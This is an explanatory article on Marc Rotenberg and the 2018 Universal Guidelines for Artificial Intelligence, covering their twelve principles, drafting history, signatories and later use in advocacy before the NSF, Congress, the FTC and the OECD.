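# Marc Rotenberg and the Universal Guidelines for AI

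## What are the Universal Guidelines for AI, and who is Marc Rotenberg?

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (the Guidelines, or UGAI) are twelve short principles on how governments and companies should use automated systems that affect people's rights. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Marc Rotenberg, an American privacy lawyer, organised the drafting and presented the text. He was then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Washington research and advocacy group that had set up the coalition.

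The release took place alongside the annual International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, a meeting of the regulators who enforce privacy law. More than 1,500 people attended that year, according to EPIC's *ICDPPC 2018 Conference Highlights* (2018). The Public Voice held its own symposium there, with panelists including the chair of the European Data Protection Board and the heads of the British, Irish and Argentine authorities. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, immediately endorsed the Guidelines. More than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations had already signed, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018). The signatories included the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov.

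In the same announcement, EPIC, a sponsor of the Guidelines, called them "the first human rights framework for AI". That claim is doubtful, since the Guidelines' own reference list includes the Toronto Declaration, a human rights statement on machine learning from earlier in 2018. The regulators adopted a different text that day, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Buttarelli's office wrote with the French and Italian authorities.

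In a speech at Harvard a month earlier, Rotenberg had explained why a privacy lawyer would take up AI. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Algorithmic transparency will be a key in the AI Age* (2018), he held that privacy is fundamentally about processing data on individuals fairly, more than about secrecy or confidentiality. On that view, an automated decision about a job or a prison sentence is a privacy matter even if nobody leaks any data. He compared the arguments over AI with those over government computing in the 1960s and 1970s.

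### The twelve principles

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains two rights for individuals, eight obligations for institutions and two prohibitions. The numbering below follows the original, which puts the last obligation after the prohibitions.

| Kind | Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1. Transparency | A person may learn the basis of an AI decision about them: the factors, the logic and the techniques. |
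| Right | 2. Human determination | A person may insist that a human being makes the final decision. |
| Obligation | 3. Identification | The public must be able to find out which institution is responsible for a system. |
| Obligation | 4. Fairness | Institutions must keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of their systems. |
| Obligation | 5. Assessment and accountability | An institution must weigh a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and must answer for its decisions. |
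| Obligation | 6. Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions must make sure that decisions have all three qualities. |
| Obligation | 7. Data quality | Institutions must know where their input data came from and check that they are sound and relevant. |
| Obligation | 8. Public safety | Where a system controls physical devices, the institution must assess the dangers and put safety controls in place. |
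| Obligation | 9. Cybersecurity | Institutions must secure their systems against attack. |
| Obligation | 12. Termination | An institution must shut a system down if human control of it is no longer possible. |
| Prohibition | 10. Secret profiling | No institution may run a secret profiling system. |
| Prohibition | 11. Unitary scoring | No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. |

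Most of the principles are a sentence or two long, so interpreting them depends heavily on the note published with them, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018). In it, the drafters declined to define AI, beyond assuming that it involves some degree of automated decision-making, and limited the Guidelines to systems that affect people's rights. The Guidelines would presumably cover a program that ranks job applicants but not one that schedules machine repairs in a factory.

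The Memorandum also softens the second principle considerably. A person cannot decide each turn of a driverless car's wheel, so the drafters asked instead for a person to assess the outcome when an automated system fails. On transparency, they conceded that an individual may be unable to interpret a particular decision, but they still required institutions to ensure that it can be explained. They read the fifth principle strictly. The main purpose of the assessment it requires is to decide whether a system should exist at all, and the project should stop if the assessment reveals substantial risks.

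The eleventh principle, on all-purpose scores, is the only one that applies solely to national governments. The drafters saw some risk that companies would create such scores too, but thought that competition and regulation might restrain a company, while nothing would counterbalance a government's score.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's scoring model rejects a woman's car loan application because a data broker has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her file. EPIC raised this type of error with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) three days after the Brussels release. The group warned in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) that one incorrect item passing between data brokers can affect a person's chances of getting a job, credit or affordable health insurance.

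Under the first principle, the bank would have to tell the applicant which factors counted against her and how the model used them, and she would then discover the debt that is not hers. Under the second, she could have a member of staff make the final decision. If the Memorandum's softer reading applies, the bank does not need to have a person review every application, but someone must review hers once the system has gone wrong.

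The bank's list of obligations is longer, and it must meet most of them before she applies. It must evaluate the model's purpose and risks before using it. It must know where the broker's data came from and whether they are any good, which in her case it evidently did not. It must make its responsibility public, which matters most when an outside firm built the model and each company could blame the other. It must also guard against unfair bias. According to the Memorandum, checking outcomes is not enough, and the bank must also ask whether the model amplifies an existing injustice. It must secure the system and may not keep a secret profile of her. The public safety obligation does not apply, because a loan model does not control a physical device, and neither does the ban on unitary scoring, because the bank is not a government.

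None of this guarantees her the loan, because a loan officer could correct the file, review it again and refuse her on other grounds. The Guidelines also contain no deadline for the bank's answer and no regulator or court to which she could complain. She would need legislation for that, and some has existed since the 1970s. EPIC told the NSF that transparency is a foundation of most modern privacy law, citing the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Privacy Act of 1974.

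### The debt to data protection law

The division of the text into rights and duties comes from fair information practices, rules that put obligations on whoever collects and processes personal information and give rights to the people it concerns. These practices underlie the US Privacy Act, which covers the federal government's use of personal data, and the 1980 privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The Guidelines list both as references. The Public Voice explained in the Memorandum that the words "individuals" and "institutions" follow the usage of fair information practices. The drafters chose "institution" over the more familiar "organization" to stress that the duties are permanent.

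Nearly every principle therefore identifies who is responsible for carrying it out. The wording "Institutions must ensure" gives that responsibility to institutions, whereas "AI should be fair" would leave it unassigned.

Some of the content also comes from data protection law. The Memorandum traces transparency to the Privacy Act, European Union data protection law and the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a data protection treaty of 1981. It derives the ban on unitary scoring from data protection lawyers' distrust of universal identifiers, single numbers that make it possible to profile a person across many sets of records. It gives no legal source for the termination obligation. The main difference is that the Guidelines' duties are triggered by a decision about a person or, in the case of public safety, by a machine that can hurt someone, whereas duties under data protection law are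 triggered by the use of personal data. Participants at the Brussels symposium made a similar point when, as EPIC reported, they took the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a baseline for future AI rules and spoke informally of a "GDPR+".

Unlike the GDPR, the Guidelines are not legally binding. Private organisations proposed them, and signing them expresses support but creates no duty. The Public Voice asked others to incorporate them into ethical standards, national laws, international agreements and the design of systems. They are addressed to governments and companies. The preamble places primary responsibility on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI, although the Memorandum's definition of "institutions" covers only developers and deployers. EPIC followed the preamble's broader wording when it told the NSF, a funder, that the Guidelines applied to the agency.

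### Rotenberg, EPIC and The Public Voice

Rotenberg helped found EPIC in 1994 and led it until 2020, when he founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a network of AI policy specialists and human rights advocates. CAIDP runs research groups and a policy clinic, publishes reports on AI and democratic values, and permanently hosts the Guidelines on its website. Biographies of him should be read with some care because contributors often supply such notes themselves. The Tech Policy Press biography, *Marc Rotenberg*, says he "helped draft" the Guidelines and calls them "widely endorsed". EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), a court filing, says that EPIC itself "led the drafting".

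By then, EPIC had been fighting automated scoring for years, mostly through lawsuits to obtain government documents. EPIC (2018) listed three of these lawsuits in an August letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. They concerned the secret "risk assessments" that US Customs and Border Protection assigned to travellers, a Homeland Security programme that tried to judge from bodily and behavioural signals whether someone might commit a crime, and tools used in sentencing to predict reoffending.

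EPIC established the Public Voice, its international arm, to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the internet. Kanteron Systems' *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the founding date as 1996. The Public Voice usually gathered civil society groups in the same city as an official meeting and published something while the officials were there. Rotenberg explained why at the closing session of the commissioners' conference in Brussels: "Democratic legitimacy requires public participation."

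The coalition had done something similar in November 2009, when it brought together almost two hundred privacy experts, advocates and officials in Madrid during that year's commissioners' meeting, according to EDRi's *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards*. The meeting produced The Public Voice's *The Madrid Privacy Declaration*, a ten-point statement that drew more than 100 signatories. Its first point reaffirms fair information practices. The ninth calls for a moratorium on new systems of mass surveillance, including facial recognition, until independent authorities have evaluated them. This is close to the later rule that systems must be assessed before they are deployed.

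A week before the Brussels release, CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) named the Madrid Declaration as the main reference document for the new guidelines. Civil society groups advise the OECD on digital policy through CSISAC, and Rotenberg had sat on its steering committee. The Madrid signatories mostly urged countries to ratify, enforce or respect existing instruments, while the new guidelines set out rules of their own.

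### The campaign for algorithmic transparency

EPIC had been demanding the first of those rules since at least October 2014, when Rotenberg urged member countries at an OECD forum in Tokyo to endorse "algorithmic transparency". EPIC (2014) defined this as the principle that institutions should make public the data processes that affect individuals. He hardly mentioned AI in the address, which also covered identity theft and the data breaches at Target, Home Depot and JP Morgan.

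In December 2015 he made the argument at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, in Paris. EPIC (2015) quoted him as telling the experts there that "knowledge of the algorithm is a fundamental right, a human right". EPIC announced a new programme on the subject at the same time, which probably explains why its documents give different start dates for the campaign. The date is 2014 in its comments to the NSF and 2015 in EPIC (2017) and the 2019 court complaint.

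In October 2016, at another commissioners' conference in Marrakech, Rotenberg proposed two amendments to the rules of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which robots must not harm people and must obey them. He argued that autonomous devices such as drones were gaining control over their identity and secrecy of thought, forms of privacy that should belong only to people. EPIC (2016) published this reasoning but not the wording of the amendments. The reasoning implies one rule that a machine must reveal how it makes decisions and another that it must reveal whose it is. These correspond to the first and third of the Guidelines.

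As part of the campaign, EPIC complained in 2017 to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about the secret scoring of athletes by the company Universal Tennis. In the August 2018 letter to the Senate committee, which Rotenberg and two colleagues signed, EPIC asked Congress to amend the Privacy Act so that anyone affected by an agency's algorithm-assisted decision could request an explanation. Agencies would also have to publish a notice whenever they adopted an algorithm for this purpose.

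The demand in Tokyo had been for public disclosure. The letter added that individuals should be given reasons, and the Guidelines adopted transparency in that form. The letter's line about opaque decisions that leave people wondering whether they were "accurate, fair, or even about them" appeared almost unchanged in the preamble two months later.

### The petition of July 2018

The letter was part of a dispute with the White House over who should have a say in AI policy. On 10 May 2018 the White House had held a summit on AI and American industry, with more than 100 people from business and academia, and announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the work of federal agencies. The public could attend neither the summit nor the committee's first meeting in June. EPIC called the proceedings secret. LexBlog's *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial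 Intelligence* (2018) described both meetings more mildly, as open by White House invitation only. EPIC also found that the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" and "fairness" did not appear in the official summary of the summit. The committee's charter mentioned only the private sector as a source of advice.

EPIC and the US policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, sent a petition dated 4 July to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked the office to formally request public comments on national AI policy, as it had done in 2016, according to ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018). AAAS and the engineers' association IEEE also signed. Counts of individual signers vary by date and source, from about 75 the day before the petition went out to more than 80 in MeriTalk's *Industry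 Groups Not Happy With White House AI Summit, Want RFI* and "nearly 100 experts" in EPIC's later accounts.

On 26 September the NSF invited public comments. EPIC (2018) presented this as a result of the petition, and the timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. The petitioners had wanted a consultation on national AI policy, but the NSF asked only about an update to the government's strategic plan for AI research and development. Comments were due on 26 October, three days after the Brussels symposium. In its comments, EPIC asked the NSF to adopt the Guidelines and apply them to the research it funded.

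## How were the Guidelines written, and what did Rotenberg do?

Rotenberg sought comments on the Guidelines while the NSF was gathering comments on its research plan. He asked several groups, including EPIC's advisory board, for input on a one-page document with twelve principles, according to EPIC's blog post of 15 October 2018, *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines*. The draft that The Public Voice circulated is dated 9 October, two weeks before the release in Brussels, and has an email address for comments at the top of each page.

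Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist at Purdue University, was EPIC's scholar in residence that year. She helped develop the Guidelines, according to her biography in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI*, a set of notes for a 2023 anniversary conference. She also served on the ACM's code of ethics task force in 2018 and signed EPIC's comments to the NSF with Rotenberg and a clerk. In *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) recalled that they "helped develop" the text with computer scientists and legal experts, whom they did not name.

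Accounts of Rotenberg's own role differ. His profile at the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, says he "drafted" the Guidelines. CAIDP says he "helped draft" them, both in the conference notes and in its *FALL 2025 Research Group* (2025). Others credited EPIC as a whole. Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek digital rights group that signed the Guidelines, called them "EPIC's Universal Guidelines" on the day of their release.

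The documents show that Rotenberg asked for comments, moderated a panel at the release and later spoke about the text to the commissioners, but not who wrote which principle. There is some evidence that he helped write the preamble. He and Kisselburgh quoted two of its phrases as things "we wrote", though "we" could mean the two of them or the whole group. Its sentence about opaque decisions also echoes the August letter to the Senate, which Rotenberg had signed. Only marked-up drafts or the submitted comments could establish who wrote the principles.

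### From the draft to the final text

The wording of the transparency, human determination and cybersecurity principles stayed the same between 9 and 23 October. The drafters changed the other nine principles, some substantially, and revised the preamble. The table uses the final numbering.

| Part of the text | Draft of 9 October | Final text of 23 October | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Primary responsibility lies with institutions that develop and deploy AI. | It also lies with institutions that fund AI. | Stronger |
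| 3. Identification | The public must know a system's "true operator". | The public must know the institution responsible. | Mixed |
| 4. Fairness | Systems must not reflect "bias". | Systems must not reflect "unfair bias". | Weaker, but possible to meet |
| 5. Assessment and accountability | Institutions are responsible for a system's decisions. | The same, and evaluation must come before deployment. | Stronger |
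| 6. Accuracy, reliability and validity | Decisions must also be replicable. | Replicability is gone. | Weaker |
| 7. Data quality | Secondary uses of data must stay within the original purpose. | The limit on secondary uses is gone. | Weaker |
| 8. Public safety | Institutions must assess the risks. | They must also put safety controls in place. | Stronger |
| 10. Secret profiling | No secret profile of an individual. | No secret profiling system. | Mixed |
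| 11. Scoring | No national government may score its citizens or residents. | None may keep a general-purpose score. | Weaker |
| 12. Termination | An institution must act if it "will lose control". | It must act if human control "is no longer possible". | Mixed |

The most important addition is the evaluation before deployment. Under the draft, an institution only had to answer for its system's decisions, which mostly helps people after something has gone wrong. Under the final text, the institution has to examine the system's purpose, benefits and risks first, and may then decide not to use it. The wording is softer than in the rest of the document, since this is the only principle that uses "should", and it leaves open who does the evaluating and what counts as "adequate". In the Memorandum, The Public Voice extended the duty to the period during deployment, which the principle does not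 mention.

Adding funders extended the Guidelines to bodies like the NSF, which pays for AI research but runs few of the resulting systems. EPIC was preparing its comments to the NSF at the time, and the addition suited those comments. It is unknown whether the drafters made it for that reason.

Dropping the draft's limit on secondary uses of data was the biggest retreat from data protection law, where such limits are standard. Under the draft, an employer that collected typing data for an AI system to detect fraud could not have used the same data to score productivity. The GDPR contains a similar limit, so people in the EU lost little. The draft would have added more protection in the United States, which has no general privacy law.

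Replicability would have helped people challenge decisions. If a bank can't repeat its process and get the same result, a rejected applicant has good reason to doubt the decision. The remaining duty of reliability partly overlaps with replicability, but the drafters had evidently thought the two different enough to list both.

Taken literally, the draft's ban on scoring would have covered a national school examination or a tax agency's estimate of who is likely to cheat. It would also have covered the traveller risk assessments that EPIC had sued US Customs and Border Protection over, at least for American citizens and residents. The final text permits scores with a single purpose, so EPIC would have to rely on the ban on secret profiling to object to such scores. The change makes the principle easier to defend but much narrower.

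In three cases the effect depends on the facts. "True operator" suggests looking behind a front company, while "the institution responsible" makes it clearer who must answer for the system. A ban on secret profiling systems applies before anyone has been profiled, but it might miss a single secret file. For termination, the draft's "will lose control" called for action in advance, so it would have covered an institution about to lose its system to a hacker. The final version might not, because a human would still control the system. It does cover an institution that has handed control to another machine, which the draft arguably did not.

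The drafters also added a sentence to the preamble about maximising the benefits of AI, minimising the risk and protecting human rights. The phrase "human rights" appears nowhere in the draft, although EPIC would soon promote the text as a human rights framework. In the preamble's list of the values at stake, the drafters replaced "democracy" with "transparency".

### Cynthia Dwork's objection

One commenter was Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist and EPIC adviser best known for her work on differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals in them. She visited EPIC's staff to discuss the fairness obligation, which at that point still prohibited "bias" of any kind. EPIC quoted her concern that fairness has "no source of ground truth".

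Ground truth is the known right answer that engineers check a system's output against. A bank can eventually find out whether a borrower repaid a loan, so it can measure how well its model predicts repayment. But there is no record of whether it was fair to refuse someone a loan, so engineers told to make the model fair can't test whether it is until somebody defines fairness.

Rotenberg suggested that this might be a reason to leave such decisions to people rather than AI. Dwork disagreed. She thought that AI systems did little worse than people, and that something "can be useful without being perfect". Her reply is strong on fairness, because a loan officer has no ground truth either. Rotenberg's position makes more sense as an argument about responsibility. EPIC made that argument to the NSF later in the month, when it defended the right to human determination as a way to keep people accountable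 for what automated systems do.

Dwork also doubted the demand for transparency that EPIC had been making since 2014, saying that transparency might be a red herring. She favoured making code available and testing systems, but did not think transparency would solve the problem. She was more interested in interpretability, by which she meant understanding why a system treats two similar people differently when one minor factor, such as the region they live in, changes. To find this out, someone would have to run the model with the region changed and see what happened, because a list of the model's factors would not reveal it.

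The first principle partly meets her point, since it covers the logic of a decision as well as the factors. EPIC went further in its comments to the NSF, calling for rigorous testing, new tests whenever an institution moves a system to a different setting, and publication of the results so that outsiders could find unknown biases. Such testing is closer to what Dwork wanted than anything in the twelve principles.

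The blog post of 15 October still quoted the old wording, so the drafters probably changed "bias" to "unfair bias" in the eight days before the release. The change fits Dwork's objection, but no source credits her with it, and other people were also sending comments.

The Memorandum accepts that the decisions of all automated systems reflect bias and discrimination. If so, every system would have violated the draft without a qualifier such as "unfair". But the Memorandum also says there is "no simple answer" to what is unfair or impermissible, and that it often depends on context. This concedes Dwork's point more than it answers it, because an institution that wants to comply still has to decide for itself what counts as unfair.

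### The Memorandum's sources

The Memorandum does not name its authors. It connects only a few principles to particular sources, mainly in privacy law, and the rest of the background appears in an alphabetical reading list. The list includes earlier statements of AI principles, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017 and a Japanese government draft, along with statements by the ACM and the IEEE. It also includes several books for general readers, among them Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, about harmful scoring models, and Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 argument that computers should not make certain decisions. The drafters said some principles were well established and others were new, but they did not sort the twelve into those groups.

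The reading list kept growing after the release. The copy that EPIC attached to its NSF comments on 26 October has 17 items. The copy in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), also dated October 2018, has 21. The four additions are Convention 108, the Council of Europe's work on AI, and publications by the research institute Data & Society and the campaign group Privacy International. The earlier copy's explanatory text already cited Convention 108, so the additions look like routine updates. Still, the list is weak evidence of what the drafters consulted in early October.

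### The launch in Brussels

The symposium took place on the afternoon of 23 October in the Palais d'Egmont, according to the programme, The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018). Only people registered for the commissioners' conference could attend. Anita Allen, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the keynote. The first panel discussed existing law on human rights, consumer protection and competition. Rotenberg moderated the second panel, on ethics and law, which included an OECD policy analyst and three data protection regulators.

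The programme lists ten organisers from eight civil society groups, including Access Now, Privacy International and the Latin American group Derechos Digitales. EPIC handled registration and enquiries. The organisers did not necessarily write or even endorse the Guidelines. Access Now supplied two of the organisers and a panelist, but CAIDP does not list it among the organisations that endorsed the text.

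In EPIC's launch statement, Rotenberg called the Guidelines "a landmark policy framework" and a comprehensive approach to protecting individual rights. He also said he hoped governments would adopt them in national law and international agreements, which describes their status that day more fairly than "landmark" does. According to EPIC's newsletter, he used the closing session of the commissioners' conference to call for civil society to take part in the annual meeting, which "cannot be a conversation between governments and industry". He also described how the Guidelines had come about, but the newsletter does not include that account.

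The most valuable endorsement came from Giovanni Buttarelli, whose office was hosting the commissioners that week. He signed as an individual, and the online form listed affiliations "for identification only", so his signature did not commit his office or the other commissioners. The commissioners had their own declaration, which authorities from more than 15 countries backed, according to Digital Watch's *Data protection and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI* (2018). CAIDP later dedicated its anniversary page to Buttarelli's memory.

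Allen also backed the Guidelines at a press conference that Buttarelli's office organised, where she sat beside Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. She named fairness, transparency and accountability as foundational ethical principles, according to EPIC's *Professor Allen Backs AI Universal Guidelines at Press Event in Brussels*. She was a member of EPIC's board, so her support was hardly independent.

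### Who signed

People could sign the Guidelines before the wording was final. The Michael Dukakis Institute, where Rotenberg sat on a committee, reprinted the draft, including its ban on all national scores, in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) and announced that individuals and organisations could already sign. Some early signatories may therefore have endorsed a somewhat different text from the one released in Brussels.

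The numbers rose quickly at first, from 150 experts and 40 organisations at the release to over 200 individuals and 50 organisations two days later (EPIC, 2018). By the following February, the total was more than 250 experts and 60 organisations in 40 countries, according to EPIC's *Representatives Lawrence and Khana Introduce Resolution on AI Policy* (2019). In 2021, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg reported more than 300 experts and 60 organisations.

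For the fifth anniversary in 2023, CAIDP reopened the declaration and invited anyone to sign. It listed the earlier signatories under the heading "2018", with about 330 entries for individuals and 76 for organisations, and separately listed 117 individuals who signed in 2023. The "2018" heading is probably not quite accurate, because Kanteron Systems, a Spanish company listed under it, did not announce its endorsement until January 2020.

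Many of the individual signatories are prominent in their fields:

- **Computing:** Harold Abelson, Ben Shneiderman and Terry Winograd, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier.
- **Bias in automated systems:** Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Solon Barocas and Cathy O'Neil.
- **Law:** Danielle Citron, Frank Pasquale, Tim Wu and Jonathan Zittrain.
- **Technology and society:** Shoshana Zuboff, Sherry Turkle and Helen Nissenbaum.

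The organisations that signed are mostly consumer, privacy and civil liberties groups, such as the European consumer federation BEUC, Privacy International and Public Citizen. None of the large companies developing AI signed. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg wrote that "leading scientific and computing societies" had endorsed the Guidelines. The signatories include the AAAS and the Federation of American Scientists, but the closest to a computing society is a professional association of computer engineers in Andalusia. The ACM and IEEE did not sign, although some people affiliated with them signed as individuals.

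The list also has many errors. John Podesta, the former White House adviser, appears twice, as do at least two other people. Two of the "organisations" are "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", supposedly in Fiji, and "tsokebwank", supposedly in Nepal. Some individuals gave their affiliation as "friend", "retired" or "undergrad student", and many gave none. EPIC's first report after the release described "many" of the individual signatories as experts, which was more careful wording than the later totals.

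The 2023 signatures are weaker evidence of outside support, because sixteen of the 117 signers listed CAIDP as their affiliation. But the signers also included Wonki Min, a former South Korean vice minister who had chaired the OECD's expert group on AI. CAIDP published a message from one signer, a student researcher, who asked for additions that would better include young people.

Without the duplicates and nonsense entries, the list of signatories would still have several hundred names, enough to show that the Guidelines had wide support among privacy scholars and consumer advocates. The list is much less useful as evidence of who wrote them. In its 2023 invitation, CAIDP asked people to join the experts and organisations "who helped shape" the framework, but a signature shows only that someone approved of the text. Neither Rotenberg nor Dwork, who commented on the draft, is listed as an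 individual signatory.

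## How has Rotenberg argued for the Guidelines since 2018?

Rotenberg has mostly promoted the Guidelines through organisations: EPIC until 2020, CAIDP since then, and CSISAC at the OECD. He signed many of their filings, usually with colleagues. A signature shows that he backed a position, but his speeches, interviews and articles are better evidence of his own views.

### The research plan and Congress

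The NSF was the first government body to receive a detailed case for the Guidelines. In its comments of 26 October 2018, EPIC applied the principles to each of the seven strategies in the government's 2016 plan for AI research.

| Strategy in the 2016 plan | Principles EPIC applied |
|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research investment | The Guidelines as a whole |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Human determination |
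| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Mainly fairness |
| 4. Safety and security | Assessment and accountability, public safety, cybersecurity, termination |
| 5. Shared datasets and testing environments | Transparency, fairness, accuracy, data quality |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Fairness, assessment and accountability, accuracy, data quality |
| 7. Research workforce | Transparency, human determination, fairness, termination |

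The identification obligation and the two prohibitions do not appear under any strategy. A research agency can fund better fairness tests but can't outlaw secret profiling. The match with the seventh strategy is also loose, because that strategy concerned the country's need for AI researchers, whereas EPIC wrote about employers that use AI to hire, pay and dismiss people.

EPIC asked for more than the Guidelines require. Besides the publication of assessment results, it wanted people to have access to the data behind a decision and to know which human agents were involved, whereas the first principle mentions only factors, logic and techniques. EPIC also wanted research into how to detect when people have lost control of a system. Applying the termination obligation depends on such research because the obligation includes no test for loss of control.

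EPIC's biggest extension was to the twelfth principle, the termination obligation. It told the NSF that the obligation also applied to workplace systems that an assessment had found unfair, invalid or discriminatory. One example was an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men because it had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. But Amazon had not lost control of the tool, so the obligation as written would not have applied. The fairness obligation would have been a better basis for the demand.

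A month later, EPIC urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to put the Guidelines into US law, in a statement it dates to 30 November 2018. EPIC also objected to the secrecy of the Senate's workshops on AI, much as it had objected to the White House summit.

In January 2020, Rotenberg and two colleagues wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, recommending that the United States "implement" the OECD's AI principles and "adopt" the Guidelines (EPIC, 2020). The different verbs were appropriate, because the government had already endorsed the OECD principles but had made no commitment to the Guidelines. The letter's claim that both frameworks "flow directly from the White House AI Guidance" was less careful, because both were older than that guidance, which the White House had published in draft only the week before.

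In March, EPIC (2020) asked the White House budget office to add bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring to the guidance. It also wanted the guidance to cover the government's own use of AI, not just private companies'. The scoring ban depended on that change, because the eleventh principle prohibits unitary scoring only by governments.

These requests had little visible effect on US law. The National Law Review noted in an article about a 2019 EPIC complaint that the United States had not adopted the Guidelines into law. In 2020, EPIC was still asking for their adoption.

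### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use the Guidelines without waiting for Congress to act. It can act against a business practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The law also lets the agency consider "established public policies" as evidence. If the Guidelines counted as such a policy, a company's failure to follow them could help prove a violation.

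EPIC tried this in November 2019 against HireVue, a company that assessed job applicants for more than 700 employers, partly by analysing video interviews. EPIC's *In re HireVue* alleges that the company's denial that it used facial recognition was false and deceptive, and that its secret scoring was unfair. EPIC also alleged violations of four principles: transparency, fairness, assessment and accountability, and accuracy. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) supported these allegations partly by stating that applicants had no access to the training data, factors or logic behind their scores.

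At this point EPIC gave the two sets of principles different legal weight, calling the OECD principles "established public policies" and the Guidelines "recommended standards". This was sensible, since the US government had endorsed only the OECD principles.

EPIC soon blurred the distinction. In February 2020, Rotenberg and four colleagues signed EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, which asked the FTC to issue a general rule instead of relying on individual cases. The petition treated the Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles as established public policy frameworks and claimed that both "strictly prohibit secret profiling". The Guidelines do, but the OECD passage that EPIC quoted only calls for making people aware of their interactions with AI systems.

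Later that month EPIC complained about Airbnb's secret "trustworthiness" ratings of customers. In its announcement, EPIC (2020) listed the Guidelines among "established public policies". EPIC's case summary, *In re Airbnb*, opened with the same claim but later called the Guidelines "recommended standards" and described only the OECD principles as established public policy. After Rotenberg left, EPIC's *Supplemental Letter* on Airbnb again described the Guidelines as established public policy.

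The stronger label is hard to defend because the Guidelines were still a private proposal in February 2020, as they had been in November 2019, and more signatures could not turn them into government policy. Even if the FTC accepted the claim, it would have limited value. Under the law, the agency only "may" consider established policies, and it can't use them as the primary basis for a finding. EPIC and CAIDP both wrote that the agency "is expected to consider" such policies, though CAIDP quoted the law in a footnote to its later complaint about OpenAI.

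HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would stop using facial analysis. EPIC (2021) reported that the company had acknowledged the public outcry, to which EPIC's complaint probably contributed. The Guidelines' role is less clear, because the complaint also included a separate charge of deception over facial recognition. By the company's own account, facial expressions made up only 10% to 30% of a score, and language made up the rest.

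The petition for a general rule got less of a response. The FTC confirmed receiving it but declined to comment further, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). Until September 2021, the agency did not have to respond to such petitions. It later took a first step towards rules on commercial surveillance, including errors and discrimination by algorithms, but there is no evidence that EPIC's petition prompted this.

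### The complaint about OpenAI

Rotenberg returned to the FTC with CAIDP in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) asked the agency to investigate the company, halt further commercial deployment of its GPT models and require independent assessment before any future deployment. CAIDP quoted five of the Guidelines and stated that the Guidelines were "established public policies".

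Two of CAIDP's main charges went beyond the final text of the Guidelines. CAIDP objected that GPT-4's outputs could not be "proven or replicated", but the drafters had removed replicability from the accuracy principle before the Brussels release. It also objected that no one had assessed GPT-4 independently before deployment, but the fifth principle requires an "adequate evaluation", not an outside evaluator. OpenAI had published an account of its own testing, so it could have argued that it met the principle. CAIDP's best reply would have been that a company's own tests are not adequate when they reveal serious risks and the company releases the product anyway. The Memorandum supports that reply, because it calls for a project to stop if an assessment reveals substantial risks.

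The FTC did not acknowledge the complaint at first. A CAIDP representative raised it at one of the agency's open meetings, and CAIDP filed more evidence on 10 July. Soon afterwards, newspapers reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. CAIDP found that the FTC's questions closely followed the issues in CAIDP's filings. After the complaint, BEUC, a signatory of the Guidelines, also called for investigations in Europe.

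Rotenberg discussed the campaign that month on the Carnegie Council podcast *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023). He said he had seen a good opportunity because his earlier FTC complaints about Google and Facebook had succeeded. The host, Wendell Wallach, considered CAIDP's effort the most visible, but said it was hard to know who else might have prompted the FTC to act. CAIDP had got the investigation it wanted but not the halt. In November it was still urging the agency to move forward and order safeguards.

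### At the OECD

Rotenberg had more direct access to decision-makers at the OECD. He belonged to AIGO, the expert group that did the preparatory work for the organisation's AI principles. Of the 55 members the OECD lists, 33 represented governments or the European Commission, four represented business, two trade unions and one the technical community. Another 13 were invited experts, and Rotenberg and Suso Baleato represented CSISAC. One of the American officials was Jim Kurose of the NSF, the agency that EPIC was asking to adopt the Guidelines.

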